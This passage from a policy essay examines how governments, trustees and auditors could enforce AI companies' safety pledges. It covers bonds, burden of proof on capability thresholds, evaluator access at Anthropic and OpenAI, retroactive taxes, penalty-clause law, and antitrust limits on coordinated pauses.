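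The trustee should keep the bond for some time after the notice period ends. Otherwise, a company could secretly break its pledge, give notice, and get its money back before anyone found out. A company could also use a rolling commitment, which it renews every year well before the current term expires. If it didn't renew, its rivals would know in advance when it would be free to leave.

*Who Can Say No?* recommends that supervision contracts specify what happens if a developer withdraws, restructures or tries to evade the contract, for example by moving its most valuable work to a new subsidiary or another country. The paper argues that even a well-written contract would probably hold only willing companies, and that supervising the most powerful systems will eventually need laws. A bond is the only stake a company can't take with it when it moves, because the trustee already has the money.

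## Who would establish the breach, and would the law allow the penalty?

In the previous section's examples, the government or a trustee had a 60 percent chance of catching an AI company in a breach and collecting the penalty, which may be optimistic. Maryland could charge Under Armour for 344 missing jobs because both sides could count them. It is much harder to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, even when the threshold is a number and an outsider has seen the company's figures.

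### A disputed factor of two

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. In its public Risk Report of August 2026, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, also read a private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company admitted that the overall factor might plausibly have passed two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

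METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR also estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

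The same evidence can give opposite results depending on who has to prove what. Suppose a contract charged Anthropic $3.3 billion for passing a factor of 2 without extra safeguards, and the only evidence was the 1.9 estimate. If its interval is read as a rough probability, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is a little over a third. An American civil court normally requires a claim to be more likely true than not, so Anthropic would owe nothing. If the contract instead required safeguards unless the company could rule out a factor of 2, Anthropic would owe the full amount, because the interval runs up to 2.8.

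Putting the burden of proof on the company seems right for dangerous capabilities, and it resembles the buffer Karnofsky recommended. It would also penalize some companies whose models are below the threshold, so the extra safeguards should be cheap enough to apply when in doubt.

Other thresholds are much vaguer. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, criticizes Meta's thresholds for relying on phrases such as "significant uplift" and suggests lists of observable results instead, such as a research team with the model working more than twice as fast as unaided teams. The Anthropic case suggests that companies and evaluators would argue about that test too.

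The evidence also gets weaker as models improve. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that by February 2026, Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of the company's tests for working independently, so its finding about their capabilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Such a survey can inform an honest company, but it would be poor evidence if an unfavorable answer cost the respondents' employer $3.3 billion.

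### What an auditor would need to see

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors, describes what auditors would need to check a company's safety claims properly. According to the paper, they would have to look beyond the released model, because a company can do harm with a model it uses only internally. They would need to interview staff and see the model's internals, how the company trained it, how it allocated computing power and who approved which decisions. They should also choose their own tests instead of repeating the company's.

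The paper sorts audits into four levels. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more confidential material and examine the whole company. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, and only the fourth would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

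This is a serious problem for any penalty that depends on an audit. An audit that relies on the company's honesty can help a company that wants to find its mistakes, but it is much weaker when the company knows a finding will cost it billions. For now, a penalty would mostly catch breaches that are visible from outside, that an employee reports, or that the company doesn't think to hide.

Most evaluators haven't had even second-level access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often get limited model access and little information or time. The European code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

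Audit findings can also become misleading when a company updates its model, so *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that each finding lapse when its assumptions stop holding. A contract would need the same rule, or a company could defend an unsafe release with an audit of an earlier version.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same, with "employee-like access". Both have begun, on different terms:

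| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Who | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| What they can see | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors do | Model versions, code, training data and monitoring records, as each assessment requires |
| What they can't | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Internal Slack messages |
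| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential evidence |

Anthropic has come much closer to keeping its promise. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the company can't veto METR's findings, but METR is the only evaluator with those terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Accenture, another evaluator, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay it directly for its evaluation work. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop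 AI from going rogue*).

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It called the programme a pilot, so the terms may improve.

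Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

None of these evaluators has the job of declaring a breach, and the public can't check their reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what drove the speedup would help other developers go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating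 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

His reason is good, but it only justifies keeping the evidence from the public. Courts regularly read trade secrets under seal, and a pledge could name an adjudicator with the right to see everything. Under British construction contracts, an adjudicator normally decides a payment dispute within 28 days, the losing side pays, and a court can reverse the decision later. An AI pledge could work similarly, with the trustee moving the bond into a separate account after the adjudicator's ruling and releasing it to the government only after any appeal.

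### Would penalties lead companies to test less?

A company can avoid learning that it has crossed the threshold by not running the test. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a test will show a dangerous capability, which would force the company to delay its release by eight weeks and lose $2 billion, as in the earlier example. Testing then costs the company $600 million on average. Suppose also that if the company skips the test and releases a model that has crossed the threshold, outsiders could later prove it one time in five. The expected penalty is 30 percent of 20 percent of $3.3 billion, or $198 million. Skipping the test therefore saves the company about $400 million on average, and doubling the penalty wouldn't change its decision.

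The solution is to penalize the company for not running the test. Anyone with access to its records can see whether it ran a named test by a named date, so the chance of proving this breach is close to one. A charge of slightly more than $600 million would then be enough to deter it. The company could still run the test badly, which is a good reason to let auditors choose and supervise it.

Penalties can also discourage companies from admitting what they find. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its classifiers, the automated filters that watch for dangerous content, had a gap that the company didn't notice for eleven months. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists the gap among the report's main changes. Anthropic faced no automatic penalty. If it had owed $3.3 billion, its lawyers would probably have argued that the gap wasn't a breach, or advised the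 company to fix it quietly.

The usual reply is a safe harbour of the kind described in the previous section. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, can waive the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own audits, reports it within 21 days and corrects it. The agency can still collect whatever the company gained by not complying.

In the AI example, a company that discovers its breach after one week has gained $250 million. It would return that amount if it reported the breach, but would expect to lose $660 million if it hid the breach and had a one-in-five chance of being caught, so it reports. After eight weeks, it would have to return $2 billion, so hiding is cheaper. A safe harbour therefore works for mistakes that companies find early. It doesn't reward a deliberate cheat, who would have to return the whole gain.

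*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a different kind of safe harbour, which protects good-faith researchers and auditors from legal action. That would help where fear of talking to outsiders is the obstacle.

Neither kind gives a company a reason to write a precise pledge. Anthropic kept its legal document under SB 53 much thinner than its voluntary policy, and a larger penalty would make that more tempting. A government could counter this by giving the tax credit or legal protection only for a pledge that names the test, the score and the safeguard.

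### Taxing a breach after it has happened

If a company broke a pledge and owed no penalty, voters might want the legislature to impose one afterwards. American courts give legislatures more room to do this through taxes than most people would expect.

The leading case is the Supreme Court's 1994 decision in *United States v. Carlton*. In 1986, Congress created an estate tax deduction for selling shares to a company's employee share plan. Jerry Carlton, the executor of an estate, bought 1.5 million shares in the telephone company MCI and sold them to its employee plan two days later. The estate lost about $630,000 on the shares but saved about $2.5 million in tax. Congress had meant the deduction for people who owned the shares when they died. In December 1987, it corrected the law retroactively, which eliminated the estate's deduction.

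Carlton had relied on the law as Congress wrote it, but he lost. The Court held that a retroactive tax is valid if it serves a legitimate purpose by rational means, and wrote that "tax legislation is not a promise". It also noted that Congress had acted promptly and reached back only a little more than a year. It distinguished Carlton's case from older ones about a "wholly new tax", which a person could not have foreseen. Justice O'Connor warned in a separate opinion that reaching back much further would raise serious constitutional questions.

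A 2028 tax on a model released in 2026 would be wholly new and would reach back about two years, so *Carlton* offers it little protection. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), the Court also stopped Congress from making a company that had left the coal business in 1965 pay for retired miners' health care, although the five justices in the majority didn't agree on why. Some state courts have been more permissive. Michigan's Court of Appeals allowed the state to change a business tax calculation in 2014 with effect from 2008.

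### Laws aimed at one company

The US Constitution forbids bills of attainder, laws that punish a particular person or group without a trial. In 2000, a leak shut down a nuclear reactor owned by Consolidated Edison, New York's main electricity company. The state legislature barred the company from passing the costs on to its customers. A federal appeals court struck the law down two years later because it punished one company for something it had already done.

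Courts can uphold a law that singles out a company. In 2017, Congress banned federal agencies from using products made by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. An appeals court upheld the ban in 2018 because it reasonably protected government computers and wasn't a punishment. A law that restricted one AI developer's future sales to the government might be upheld for the same reason. A tax on the past revenue of the company that released a particular model in a particular week would be much more like the New York law, even if it didn't name the company.

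### How large a penalty can be

The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a man tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without declaring it. The government sought all of it, but the Supreme Court held that taking the full amount would be grossly disproportionate to a reporting offence whose maximum fine under the sentencing guidelines was $5,000.

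That comparison could count against a penalty designed to deter. The $3.3 billion in the example is the $2 billion gain divided by the chance of collection, but a court would ask how serious the breach was. If nobody had been hurt, the company would say it had only skipped a test. The government's best answer would be that the company gained $2 billion and exposed the public to a serious risk, and that the legislature had set the amount in advance. The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether the clause protects companies, but Colorado's highest court ruled in 2019 that it does.

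Returning a tax credit with interest probably isn't a fine, because the company only gives back what it received. The surcharge is more open to challenge, and calling it a tax may not help. In 1994, the Supreme Court treated a Montana tax on illegal drugs as a punishment, partly because it applied only to people who had committed a crime. A tax that applied only to models released in breach would be open to the same argument.

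### Penalty clauses in American and English contracts

If the penalty is in a contract, American courts compare it with the expected or actual loss, a rule that Furton wanted them to drop for subsidy deals. They are more lenient when the loss is hard to prove, as in the Owens-Brockway case. But a government that demanded $3.3 billion for an early release that hurt nobody would have trouble showing that it had expected to lose that much.

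England used a similar test until 2015, when the UK Supreme Court decided *Cavendish v Makdessi*. Talal El Makdessi had sold control of a Middle Eastern advertising group for up to $147.5 million, then broken his promise not to compete with it. Under the contract, the breach cancelled his last two instalments and let the buyer acquire his remaining shares at a price that left out goodwill. The court enforced both terms. It held that a clause is a penalty only if it imposes a burden "out of all proportion" to the other side's legitimate interest in having the promise kept. In a companion case, it upheld an £85 charge for a driver who overstayed almost an hour in a free car park, although the overstay had cost the operator nothing directly.

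Under the English rule, a government or a group of developers could point to its interest in preventing a catastrophe, which is much larger than any loss it could prove. That should make a deterrent clause easier to defend, though no English court is known to have considered one for an AI pledge.

The English court also distinguished penalties from terms that set the price or the conditions for earning it. Paying a company only after it performs should therefore be legally safer than charging it for a breach, even when the amounts are the same.

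American governments can also require a bond by statute. In *Clark v. Barnard* (1883), Rhode Island had allowed a railroad to extend its line on condition that it post a $100,000 bond guaranteeing that it would finish on time. The company went bankrupt without finishing, and the Supreme Court let the state keep the whole sum without proving any loss.

The table shows how much depends on acting before the breach.

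| Legal objection | Penalty created after the breach | Penalty enacted or agreed before it |
|---|---|---|
| Retroactivity | Serious, especially for a new tax that reaches back more than about a year | Falls away |
| Bill of attainder | Serious if the law singles out the company that broke its pledge | Falls away for a general rule or a contract the company signed |
| Excessive fine | Applies to anything meant as punishment | Still applies |
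| Contract penalty rule | Doesn't arise, because there is no clause | Applies to a surcharge in a contract, but not to one in a statute |

A law can still cover very few companies. SB 53, for example, applies to every developer with more than $500 million in revenue, including those that reach that size later, and a company can read it before deciding whether to release a model.

### May rivals agree to pause and punish defectors?

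Anthropic's research institute wrote in 2026 that the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026) writes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that American antitrust law could make an agreement to do so illegal.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds whatever the justification. One of these is an agreement to limit output, and a pause is in form an agreement by competitors to stop making and selling new products.

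The legal risk depends on the design. A company that pauses on its own makes no agreement, so it faces little risk. A formal agreement to pause when a model fails a test, one of the versions that Alaga and Schuett proposed, carries the most risk. Having each developer sign a separate contract with a shared auditor is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop its competitors' work. Felstead points out that the notification, verification and penalties that make a pause effective also help prove that an illegal agreement exists.

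In the 1930s, American dress designers agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. Their guild inspected shops, audited members' books, ran its own tribunals and fined those who broke the rules. The Supreme Court held the scheme illegal in 1941 and objected that the guild had acted as a private government. An arrangement in which developers audited and fined each other would look uncomfortably similar.

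Courts might not accept safety as a defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about catastrophic AI risks, but a company's lawyers would have to weigh the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss. State attorneys general could sue even if the federal government did not.

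Individual bonds may be safer, since each company could deposit its own money under its own terms. But if every bond took effect only when the others did, a court might infer an agreement among the companies.

Felstead prefers a law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy, but he doubts that Congress will pass one soon. In the meantime, the Justice Department and the FTC are reviewing their guidance on collaboration between competitors and could explain when they would weigh a pause's benefits instead of condemning it automatically. Such guidance wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or the states.

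Government sponsorship could help, but informal approval isn't enough. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that officials had known about their joint buying programme, but the Supreme Court ruled that officials' tacit approval gave no immunity. The White House accord of September 2026 probably offers no more protection.

The Defense Production Act allows the president to sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate pandemic medical supplies. But the Act requires a threat to national defence and is usually used to increase production, so using it for a pause would be hard to justify. The president would also have to support the pause.

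### Repayment can't undo a catastrophe

If a company's model helped someone kill a million people, taking back $3.3 billion would be almost meaningless, because the company might be bankrupt and no amount of money would bring back the dead.

The best reply is that the penalty should fall due when the company skips the safeguard, before any harm occurs and while there may still be time to withdraw the model. It can also deter the breach without matching the harm. Suppose an early release would gain the company $2 billion but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people. That is 1,000 expected deaths, which American regulators would value at roughly $13 billion. A penalty that reliably costs the company more than $2 billion is enough, even though it covers a small part of the harm.

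A clawback deters only if the people in charge expect to pay it and care about the money. A chief executive who believes that the first company to build a much more powerful system will dominate the world economy won't be deterred by a $3.3 billion penalty. Even well-sized penalties sometimes fail, and a failure rate that is tolerable for job subsidies might not be for biological weapons. The most dangerous releases therefore need a way to stop them, such as a court order or a requirement to have a licence to run the model. A clawback would be better suited to enforcing the earlier steps, including testing the model, securing its weights and giving auditors access.

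### Companies a government wants to protect

A government may also refuse to punish a company it considers vital. CNBC reports that President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and shown little interest in restraining an industry that is driving the economy and the stock market. The officials who wouldn't bill a local employer were similarly reluctant, but here the fear of helping China makes the reluctance stronger. If the government would collect from such a company only one time in four, the penalty would have to rise to $8 billion to outweigh a $2 billion gain, and officials would be even less willing to demand that much.

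In 2017, ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, admitted breaking US sanctions and promised, among other things, to discipline the employees responsible. Instead, it paid many of them their full bonuses. In April 2018, the US Commerce Department imposed a seven-year ban on American companies supplying ZTE, which soon had to stop its main operations. President Trump, who was negotiating with China over trade, then said too many Chinese jobs were being lost. Within three months, the government replaced the ban with a $1 billion penalty and another $400 million in escrow, which ZTE would lose if it broke the new terms.

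The government decided that a penalty that would have destroyed the company was too severe to carry out, but it did collect a large sum. That suggests using financial penalties for strategically important AI companies, since a company can pay billions of dollars and keep working. Fining the executives who approved the breach would interfere even less with the company's research. If the money were already in escrow, officials who wanted to be lenient would have to visibly decide to give it back.

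Giving several authorities the power to enforce also helps. California sued OpenAI less than two months after the accord, while the White House was still relying on companies to police themselves. The European Commission can fine American developers without Washington's approval. But Congress could override state laws, and the American government could threaten Europe with tariffs to protect its companies. A trustee in another country would be harder to pressure, but a government might not let a company it considers vital send billions of dollars, or its chips, abroad as a guarantee.
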